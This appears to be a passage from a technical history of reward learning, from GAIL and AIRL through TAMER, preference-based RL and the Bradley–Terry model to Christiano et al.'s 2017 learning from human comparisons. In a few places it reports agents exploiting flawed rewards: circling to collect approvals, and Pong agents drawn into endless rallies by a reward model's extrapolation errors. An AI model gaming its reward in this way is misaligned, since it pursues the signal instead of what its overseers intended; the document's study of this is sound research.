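Recovering a reward may be unnecessary if one only wants a policy. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked what policy would result from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward. They described a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. They proved that, for maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward, the resulting policy has the same occupancy measure as the expert. Restricting the reward to weighted sums of features gives a weaker requirement, that the policy match the expert's feature expectations.

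Exact matching isn't practical with a few recordings, because most state-action pairs never appear in them and the learner would have to avoid all of those. Ho and Ermon's method, usually called GAIL, instead uses a classifier to measure how far apart the two occupancy measures are. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real photographs. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the image generator:

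1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train a classifier to estimate D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the expert and not from the policy.
3. Give the policy a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is higher for pairs that look more like the expert's.
4. Improve the policy with a small step of reinforcement learning and return to step 1.

If the policy brakes less often than the expert, for example, the classifier learns to associate braking with the expert, and the reward for braking rises. Training has succeeded when the classifier can do no better than output ½ for every pair.

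Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using expert demonstrations from programs trained on the true reward. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Two methods that matched only linear features did worse than random actions on a task with a four-legged "ant". But behavioural cloning needed less data than GAIL on one arm-reaching task, and GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert had.

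*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes GAIL as the best-known method of its kind. But GAIL doesn't produce a usable reward function. When training succeeds, its classifier ends up outputting ½ everywhere, so a new agent would get the same reward for everything.

### Recovering a reward from the classifier

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how a classifier could yield a reward. An ordinary GAN has no formula for the probability of an image, but a policy does give the probability of each action. If the classifier has the form

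D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ)) / Z) / (exp(−c(τ)) / Z + q(τ))

then training it is mathematically equivalent to guided cost learning. The program already knows q, so the classifier only has to learn the cost and the constant Z. At the end of training D is still ½ everywhere, but the cost inside it is not constant.

This was a theoretical result. When Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented it, it failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks. The classifier judged whole trajectories, so it easily overfitted the demonstrations and gave the policy little useful information. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges one action at a time. It keeps the loop of GAIL but uses a classifier of the form

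D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

and gives the policy a reward of log D − log(1 − D). This simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s), which is the learned reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, as in maximum causal entropy.

However, D = ½ means that exp f(s, a) equals the expert's probability of taking action a. The learned f therefore rewards the expert's actions themselves. If someone swapped the two buttons in the column of five cells from the first section, an agent trained on f would fail just as a copied policy does.

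Fu and colleagues fixed this by splitting f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part with h has the form of potential shaping, so it can absorb the difference between a state's immediate reward and its long-term value, leaving the reward in g. After training, one keeps g and discards h. They proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and training finds the best possible solution. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still starts from this result.

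The proof also needs a condition on how states are connected, which can fail even in simple worlds. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move leads to a neighbouring cell. All paths from the same start alternate between black and white in the same order, so a bonus on every white cell adds the same amount to each path's reward, and no demonstration can reveal it. A "stay" action is enough to satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the usual robot simulations or Atari games satisfy it.

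Fu and colleagues tested whether the learned reward g would transfer to a changed environment. In a small maze, they moved the opening from one side to the other. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced policies that found the new way to the goal. They then used a reward learned from a running ant to train an ant with two shrunken, disabled front legs. This ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130.3. The policy learned by GAIL scored −58.8, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

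When the environment stayed the same, AIRL with a less restricted reward performed about as well as GAIL. On the simulated "half-cheetah", AIRL with a state-only reward scored about half as much as the less restricted version, so the form of reward that transfers best may work less well on the original task.

Success on some benchmarks may also be weak evidence that a program has learned the expert's reward. Gleave and Toyer cite an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues on a one-legged hopping robot, where an episode ends if the robot falls. A constant positive reward for every step before the end was enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. Some IRL programs can only output positive rewards, so they could pass this test without learning anything from the expert.

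### From robot joints to pixels

The humanoid simulation describes its state with 376 numbers, while an Atari game, after the usual preprocessing, has 28,224, one for each pixel in four small grey images. A difference of a few pixels can also decide the reward, for example when a shot just misses its target. By 2018, reinforcement learning that used the game's own points as the reward beat human players on about 70% of Atari games, but no IRL method had reached human level on any of them.

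Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, adapted AIRL to images by using convolutional networks, which are designed for image recognition. This version never did better than random play on Atari. They then made three changes:

- They trained the classifier on recordings from several recent versions of the policy, because the latest 1,024 steps alone were too few.
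- They rescaled the rewards after each update of the classifier, so that the policy would not have to adjust to changes in their average size.
- They trained a separate network to compress each screen into a short list of numbers, and used this list as the input to the reward network. Standard compression networks often lost the ball in Pong, so theirs assigned each pixel to one of a few types of object.

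The demonstrations were eight recordings of an expert program trained on the game's score. In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert, though results varied a lot between runs. Using more recordings from the policy helped most, and compressing the images made no difference.

Enduro, an Atari racing game, was much harder. The expert scored over 400 points, while the unmodified method scored zero, the same as random play. The improved versions scored some points, and their policies learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars.

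One cause was overfitting. The classifier could recognise the particular recordings in its training data instead of learning what good driving looks like, and it often rejected new recordings of the same expert. Compressing the images greatly reduced this problem in Enduro. But adding recordings raised the policy's score more than compression did, so overfitting was probably not the only obstacle.

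Later descriptions of these results differ. Gleave and Toyer list "some Atari games" among AIRL's successes, while *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes the tests as unsuccessful despite near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. The Enduro scores fit the second description better. Learning from demonstrations on Atari has improved since then, as the Pong scores of IQ-Learn and QVIRL show, but the expert demonstrators in that work were also programs trained using the game's points.

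## 2008–2014: learning from ratings and comparisons instead of demonstrations

The methods so far learn from demonstrations, but people can recognise good behaviour in many tasks they cannot perform. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that a robot may have more motors than anyone can control through a simple interface, and that only an expert can fly a simulated helicopter. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, note that a person can hardly take the place of one small robot in a swarm, and that designers usually know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do.

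### Training by approval

Knox and Stone introduced an alternative to demonstrations in *TAMER* (2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it is doing and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these signals from the state and the action, and takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

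The prediction can be a weighted sum w · f(s, a), where f(s, a) is a list of features of the state and action. When the trainer sends a signal h, the program changes the weights:

w ← w + η (h − w · f) f

Here η is a small step size. If the prediction is 0.2 and the trainer sends 1, the prediction for similar situations goes up. If the trainer sends nothing, the weights don't change, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

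The agent does not add up future signals or plan ahead, because the trainer already considers an action's later effects when judging it. In the mountain car problem, for example, a trainer can approve of backing away from the goal to gain speed. The signal therefore resembles a Q-value more than a reward, and Knox and Stone warn that it is "not an exact replacement" for a reward function. An agent that added up approvals as if they were rewards could go in circles to collect more of them, like the agent that learned to ride a bicycle in a loop.

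People also need time to react. The mountain car agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer pressed each key in response to something the agent did 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as a new action begins, the action that has just ended gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

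Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained mountain car agents. At least a quarter of each group could not program. After the Tetris trainers had done two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. An earlier learning program had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. The best programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

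On the mountain car task, the human-trained agents did better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts, although the algorithm was tuned for performance over 20 attempts. After that, the two performed about equally. In both tasks, Knox and Stone explained the true score to the trainers and asked them to maximise it. The results therefore show that people can teach quickly, but they don't show how well people can teach a goal that has no score.

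Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that a move they approve of in the first game gets no approval in the fifth. If so, the agent has to predict the trainer's approval while the standard for it keeps changing.

### Ranking a robot's attempts

A person who only says which of two attempts is better does not need a consistent rating scale, or any scale at all. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of football, where a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but nobody can say by how much. It also cites an earlier study of cancer treatment that assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. The earlier researchers had noticed that such numbers strongly influenced the results.

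Akrour and colleagues used comparisons to train simulated robots with eight infrared sensors and two motors. After each attempt at the task, the expert ranks it against the earlier attempts. To describe an attempt, the program groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the share of time u that the robot spent in each. The predicted quality of an attempt is w · u, where w gives each cluster a weight that acts as a reward for each step spent there. The program finds the weights by solving almost the same problem as in maximum margin planning, except that the better attempt in each ranked pair should outscore the worse one by a fixed margin of 1. It then makes random changes to the best controller so far, tries the variants, and shows the expert one that has a high predicted quality and differs from earlier attempts.

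In one test, a robot controlled by a small neural network with 121 parameters had to cross a maze. The expert had to see 39 attempts on average before the robot reached the goal, compared with 140 when the expert judged every variant. The number of comparisons was higher, because placing an attempt in a ranking can take several. When the program tried to predict quality from the controller's parameters instead of the robot's behaviour, it learned very little, because a tiny change in one parameter can turn the robot left instead of right at an obstacle and change everything it does afterwards.

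### Choosing what to ask

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the expert's work to one comparison per attempt, between the new attempt and the best so far. They also chose the attempts more carefully. Many weight vectors w agree with the expert's answers up to a given point. For each of these, the program takes the predicted quality of the candidate or of the current best, whichever is higher, and averages the results:

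expected utility of selection = E_w [max(w · u_new, w · u_best)]

Suppose two weight vectors are equally plausible and the current best has a quality of 1 under both. A safe candidate with a quality of 1.1 under both scores 1.1. A risky candidate has a quality of 2 under one and 0 under the other. Its average quality is 1, but it scores (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, because the expert will keep the current best if the candidate turns out to be worse. Computing this average exactly is too slow with many clusters, so APRIL solves the margin problem twice, once for each possible answer, and combines the two solutions.

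Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on the mountain car task, where the controller had 37 parameters, and on a simulated cancer treatment, where it had 397. In both, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning, which had received a full expert demonstration. A program made the comparisons, and for the cancer task it preferred whichever treatment left the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), the same researchers tried the approach on a small physical robot, the e-puck.

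### Ranking actions

Fürnkranz and colleagues compared single actions instead of whole attempts. In a given state, their program simulates two actions several times, follows the current policy after each, and checks which action leads to better results. It then trains a classifier for every pair of actions to predict the better one from the state. The classifiers' votes rank the actions, and the new policy takes the top-ranked one. The program repeats this process with the new policy, without ever producing a reward function.

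Ranking actions makes better use of simulations than the earlier method it builds on, which learns from a state only if one action is clearly better than all the others. A ranking can be learned from any pair of actions that differ clearly. In a pole-balancing task with nine possible pushes, 78% of the states had at least one such pair, while 27% had a clear best action.

Their cancer experiment did not need a numerical value for a patient's death. The program ranked treatments the patient survived above those the patient did not. Between two treatments the patient survived, it preferred one if neither its peak toxicity nor its final tumour size was higher, and otherwise left them unranked. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower risk of death than random doses or any of four fixed doses.

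However, the program made 10 comparisons for each of the six pairs of doses in every state. Even with only one state from each of the 1,000 training patients, that is 60,000 comparisons in each round, which is feasible with a simulator but not with a doctor.

### Short clips and a posterior over policies

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked for judgments of short clips. Two policies start from the same state and run for a few steps, and the expert says which clip is closer to the desired behaviour. The program maintains a probability distribution over the parameters θ of the policy that the expert has in mind. Let d₁ and d₂ be the expected distances between the two clips and what that policy would do from the same start. The expert prefers the first clip with probability

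P(first | θ) = Φ((d₂ − d₁)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in the expert's judgment. With distances of 1 and 2 and σ = 1, the probability is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. Multiplying such probabilities by a prior gives the posterior, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but over policies instead of rewards.

Wilson and colleagues used two methods to choose queries. The first draws two policies from the posterior and looks for a starting state from which they behave differently. The second picks the query expected to change the posterior most. The second method usually worked slightly better but took about ten times as much computation.

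They tested the method on four control tasks, using policies with 12 to 100 parameters. On the mountain car task, 50 queries chosen for their effect on the posterior did as well as more than 500 random ones, many of which compared clips that were hard to tell apart. Choosing queries hardly helped with a two-link swinging robot, for which 25 random queries were enough. It didn't help much with balancing a bicycle either, because clips that started near balance easily separated good policies from bad ones.

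The simulated expert in these tests had a hand-designed target policy and answered according to the formula above. The program's model of the expert was exactly right as a result, which is unlikely with a person. A target policy also lacks the advantages of a learned reward, such as the ability to transfer to a changed environment.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Wilson and colleagues' normal noise goes back to a model of perception that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952 that is easier to work with. Bradley had been working on taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives an example from the original paper in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each option i has a positive worth π_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability

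P(i preferred to j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

For the first judge, the estimated worths of the three diets were 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47, so this judge would choose the second diet over the first nine times out of ten. The second judge liked the first diet best, and the two judges' pooled answers showed no significant difference between the diets. Fitting a single set of worths to several people can hide their disagreement.

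The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula for chess players in the 1920s, and the Elo ratings in chess are closely related. To apply it to clips, let the worth of a clip be exp(R), where R is the sum of the rewards in the clip. Then

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and α = 1. If the rewards add up to 2.0 in the first clip and 1.0 in the second, the model's probability that an annotator prefers the first clip is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. The learned reward function is the one that makes the recorded answers most probable, and from 2017 researchers trained neural networks this way.

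The formula depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂. If both clips have 25 steps and we add 0.1 to the reward of every step, the sums become 4.5 and 3.5, but the probability is still 0.731. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward, although the constant can change what an agent does, as it did in the column of five cells. If the second clip had 30 steps, the sums would be 4.5 and 4.0 and the probability would fall to 0.622, so comparisons of clips of different lengths provide information about the constant.

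As in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, only an assumption about noise fixes the scale of the reward. The probability that a person prefers the first option is 1/(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)/β)), where β is the amount of noise. A difference of 1 with β = 1 gives 0.731, and so does a difference of 10 with β = 10. The usual formula sets β to 1, so a reward difference of 1 is one that people recognise 73% of the time. Under Wilson and colleagues' normal noise with σ = 1, a difference of about 0.62 would give the same 73%. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the logistic and normal models usually fit data about equally well.

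If people always prefer the first clip, a larger reward difference fits better, so no finite estimate is best. The model also assumes that preferences are consistent. Hamilton and colleagues show that the model can be derived from the rule that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B and B to C with odds of 2.72 to 1, they must prefer A to C with odds of 7.39 to 1, a probability of 0.881. No set of rewards can reproduce the answers of someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

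### Why the tasks stayed small

Akrour and colleagues' comparison methods could learn from a couple of dozen answers because they had little to learn, since each answer rules out on average at most about half of the remaining possibilities. Wilson and colleagues supplied features by hand, such as powers and products of the mountain car's position and speed. Akrour and colleagues' clusters needed no knowledge of the task, but the number of clusters grows exponentially with the number of independent sensor and motor readings. This number is manageable for eight infrared sensors but not for the 28,224 pixels of a preprocessed Atari input.

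Judging whole attempts also wastes information. A run through the maze lasted up to 2,000 steps, and one answer does not show which steps the expert liked. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that an expert may care about only a fragment of an attempt, and suggested learning from fragments in future work. Wilson and colleagues did learn from short clips, but their method needed a simulator that could start two policies from any chosen state.

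Human judgment remained largely untested. The 28 people who trained TAMER agents gave approval and disapproval, but programs made the comparisons in the maze, mountain car, cancer and bicycle experiments. These programs could rank two nearly identical runs by a difference of a few steps, which a person might not notice.

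## 2017: deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to train a neural network on human comparisons. Without access to the true reward, their agents learned to play Atari games from the screen and to control simulated robots.

Deep reinforcement learning uses far more experience than a person could watch. Each Atari agent took 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at normal speed. A person can instead compare a few thousand pairs of short clips, and a reward model trained on the answers can supply a reward for every step. With 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips, annotators see at most 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the total.

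### Three processes at once

The system has two parts, a policy and a reward model, and both are neural networks. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to an annotator, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
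3. The reward model trains on the collected answers, leaving out the "can't tell" ones.

Unlike in Wilson and colleagues' method, the two clips usually start from different states, so one may look better only because it began in a better position. Annotators therefore received written instructions to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

The reward model keeps changing, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which they expected to cope well with a changing reward. These methods run the current policy and make actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which uses a value estimate as the expectation. For the robots they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. TRPO can explore too little when the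 reward changes, so they adjusted its bonus for varied behaviour. They left all other settings at values known to work for ordinary rewards.

Algorithms that reuse old experience need to collect less of it, but every update of the reward model makes the stored rewards out of date. A later system called PEBBLE recalculates all the stored rewards after each update. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared PEBBLE with a reimplementation of the 2017 system that used a newer policy gradient method. PEBBLE did better on most of the simulated tasks, with especially large gains in robotic manipulation.

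### From an answer to a loss

Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, and let P₁ be the Bradley–Terry probability that the annotator prefers the first clip. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log(1 − P₁)]

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. If the annotator preferred the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the annotator preferred the second, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are ½. The loss is low when the reward model gave a high probability to the answer that the annotator actually gave.

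In the earlier example, the rewards added up to 2.0 in the first clip and 1.0 in the second, so P₁ was 0.731. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives this adjustment as 0.9P₁ + 0.05, which turns 0.731 into 0.708. The loss is then −log 0.708 = 0.345 if the annotator preferred the first clip and 1.231 if they preferred the second.

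The adjustment matters most when one clip is obviously better. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but people occasionally press the wrong key even when the choice is easy. If the clips' total rewards differ by 10, one wrong answer adds about 10 to the plain loss but only about 3 to the adjusted one, so a single mistake distorts the learned reward less.

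Each human answer compares two whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step. An answer raises the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip equally and lowers that of every step in the other. In Pong, a ball in the middle of the court appears in good and bad clips alike, so the increases and decreases largely cancel. A ball slipping past the opponent's paddle appears mostly in preferred clips, so its predicted reward rises. The moments just before a point also gain some predicted reward, because they often appear in the same clip as the point.

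### Guarding against too little data

A few thousand comparisons are a small training set for a network that processes images, so the reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample, as large as the full set of comparisons but drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. On average, a sample misses about 37% (1/e) of the comparisons, the same share that Christiano and colleagues held out to check each network.

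The program adjusts a penalty on large network weights, known as L2 regularisation, to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio means that the network is memorising its training data, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong. The Atari networks also used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

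Since the comparisons do not determine the level or scale of the rewards, the program normalises each network's output and averages the results. The final rewards have a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari.

This step is easy to get wrong. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes one programmer's attempt to rebuild the system, which took eight months instead of the planned three. Training failed for a couple of months because of a mistake in normalising the rewards and the pixels. The reward model predicted the comparisons accurately throughout, so accuracy on comparisons is weak evidence that an agent can learn from the predicted rewards.

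### Which clips to show

The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the annotator. For every pair it shows, it draws about ten candidate pairs and has each network predict which clip the annotator will prefer. It then picks the pairs for which the predictions vary most. For example, it would choose a pair for which the three networks give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 over a pair for which all three give 0.5. Either answer about the first pair would show that at least one network was badly wrong, while the clips in the second pair may be equally good.

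Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. They wrote that one would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information, much as APRIL had tried to do.

In the Atari experiments, the annotator first compares 500 pairs of clips from a randomly initialised policy, and the reward model trains on these comparisons before the agent starts to learn. The rate of new comparisons then falls roughly in proportion to 5/(5 + T), where T is the number of frames in millions, so it halves after 5 million frames and drops to a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that old comparisons do not outweigh those of the agent's current behaviour.

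### Hiding the goal from the agent

Simulators can reveal the task even when the reward is hidden. The hopping-robot benchmark, for example, ends the episode when the robot falls. Christiano and colleagues removed such clues by replacing the early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about and blacking out the score on the Atari screens. They also dropped the usual penalty for large motor forces, because annotators cannot see forces in a video.

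Most of the annotators were contractors who did not know the algorithm. They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, and they received a short guide to good and bad play. In BeamRider, for example, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. As in the TAMER experiments, the annotators were conveying a goal that someone had already put into words. The benchmark results therefore show how well comparisons convey a known goal, which is easier than working out an unclear one.

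People took 3 to 5 seconds on average to give an answer, and each experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing. They saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of answers further, since even free answers would have cut the total cost by only about 60%.

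### Eight simulated robots

The first tests used eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "ant" walk. One agent per task learned from 700 human comparisons. Others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by a synthetic oracle, which always selected the clip with the higher true reward. A third group trained directly on the true reward.

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic answers, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. This fits how answers about clips spread credit over neighbouring steps. In the published version, they add that changes in reward scale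 or the bonus for varied behaviour may have contributed.

Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful as synthetic ones and equally useful. On the ant task, however, human comparisons did significantly better than synthetic ones. Part of the advantage came from the instructions, which told annotators to look first for an ant standing upright. This turned out to be useful reward shaping. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective.

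The results with human feedback are weaker evidence than those with synthetic feedback. Each synthetic curve averages five runs, but each human curve comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight tasks. The programmer who rebuilt the system found that settings that had worked once on a very simple task worked in only one of three repeats.

### Seven Atari games

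Atari was harder. Ibarz and colleagues list approximate scores for six of the seven games, which match the 2017 paper's description of its runs with synthetic answers:

| Game | 3,300 answers | 5,500 answers | Compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Clearly worse |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Both have difficulty |
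| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |

In the seventh game, Space Invaders, the agent often passed the first level but never matched an agent trained on the true score.

Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons mostly did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic comparisons. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. Christiano and colleagues give three possible reasons for the shortfall: people make mistakes, contractors who label the same run may disagree, and contractors worked at uneven rates, so many labels could come from one short stretch of the agent's learning.

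In Q*bert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming Q*bert and Breakout.

In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human feedback outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true score, and Leike and colleagues describe its play as superhuman. The player scores by overtaking cars, which an agent rarely manages by trying random actions, so neither the true score nor the synthetic oracle gave it much to learn from. Human annotators tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, and so rewarded the agent for getting closer. Deep Q-learning, a different algorithm, reached comparable results from the true score, so human feedback had made up for weak exploration rather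 than a fault in the game's own reward.

### Behaviours with no score

The researchers also taught three behaviours for which the environment had no reward, and gave the feedback themselves:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Lands upright and repeats the flip consistently |
| "Half-cheetah" running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moves forward while standing on one leg |
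| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of background confuse it |

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflipping agent collected about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the person spent less than an hour on comparisons. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. That reward takes a few lines of code and multiplies a term for backward rotation by another that grows with height and some smaller quantities. The robot trained on it also flipped, but less elegantly in the team's opinion.

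Nobody could score these behaviours, so the evidence is videos and the researchers' own judgment. These tests are the closest to the method's intended use, but they have the weakest measurements. The annotators were experts in the system, and the paper does not report whether contractors could have taught the same behaviours.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used 700 synthetic answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

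The researchers tried replacing clips with single time steps only on the robot tasks, where it made performance much worse for the same number of answers. A longer clip gives more information per answer but less per frame. People need a moment to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they take to answer grows roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true and settled on one to two seconds.

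In another variant, the oracle gave each clip's exact total reward and the network learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot and makes the numbers hard to predict. In Atari, where the program reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Using an oracle gave scores an advantage because its scores were exact, while the researchers had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

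They also ran the system with one network instead of an ensemble, and without L2 regularisation. They plotted both results but drew no separate conclusion from either. Ibarz and colleagues later used a single network.

Choosing clip pairs at random was no worse than choosing them by disagreement on some tasks, and better on others. Ibarz and colleagues also found no gain from using the ensemble to choose pairs, which slowed updates to the reward model, and they went back to random pairs. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In a simple navigation task, the pairs with the most disagreement often showed places that the current policy no longer visited. Answers about those places improved the reward model where the agent had no use for it. Asking only about recent behaviour worked considerably better.

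This explanation suits systems like PEBBLE, which choose clips from a large store of old experience. It probably does not explain the 2017 result, because Christiano and colleagues already took their candidates from the agent's latest behaviour. Researchers still disagree about how to choose clips. *UBP2* (2026) ranks pairs from the whole store by combining reward uncertainty with the predicted preference. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison loss as the 2017 work but picks pairs at random from a varied pool of early behaviour, and found that choosing by uncertainty gave only a modest improvement.

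The most revealing variant collected all its comparisons at the beginning of training. In Atari it performed badly, and the small difference in the number of comparisons, 5,000 instead of 5,500, can't explain why. The early clips show an unskilled agent. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that no annotator has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. If the model overestimates the reward for one of these situations, reinforcement learning steers the agent towards it.

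In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and hit the ball back and forth in extremely long rallies. This may be because a beginner loses many points and wins few, so the early clips rarely showed the agent scoring. If annotators had kept comparing clips as the agents trained, they would have seen the long rallies and could have preferred clips in which the agent scored. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback while the agent is learning, and not just beforehand.

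## 2018: demonstrations and comparisons combined on nine Atari games

The agents of 2017 began with random play. Some of their first clips are better than others in Pong, but in Montezuma's Revenge they are all equally useless, because the player has to cross a room full of hazards before scoring anything. Comparing these clips gives the agent almost no information. Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI set out to solve this problem and also to address how little information comparisons carry even when the clips differ, which they estimated at a few hundred bits per hour.

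An hour of demonstration contains much more information than an hour of comparisons. An annotator makes about 750 comparisons an hour, each worth at most one bit if we ignore ties. Someone who plays an Atari game for an hour chooses one of 18 joystick actions 15 times a second, or 54,000 times in all. Most of those choices are predictable from the one before, so the advantage is smaller than this rough count suggests, though still large. A demonstration also takes the agent to parts of the game that random play would never reach.

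Their agent therefore copies an expert first and then improves with the help of comparisons.

### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

Copying and improving are easier to combine if one network can do both. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had built such a system for agents with access to the game's score. It builds on deep Q-learning, in which a network takes the screen as input and estimates the Q-value of every action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally moves at random. It stores each step in a replay buffer so that training can reuse it many times.

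Hester and colleagues put the demonstrations into this buffer permanently, while the agent's own oldest steps make way for new ones. They also trained the network on the demonstrations alone before it played its first game. The loss has four terms:

J(Q) = J₁(Q) + λ₁ J_n(Q) + λ₂ J_E(Q) + λ₃ J_L2(Q)

- J₁ is the squared error in the Bellman equation over one step. The current network picks the best next action and an older copy evaluates it, because using the same network for both makes the estimates too high.
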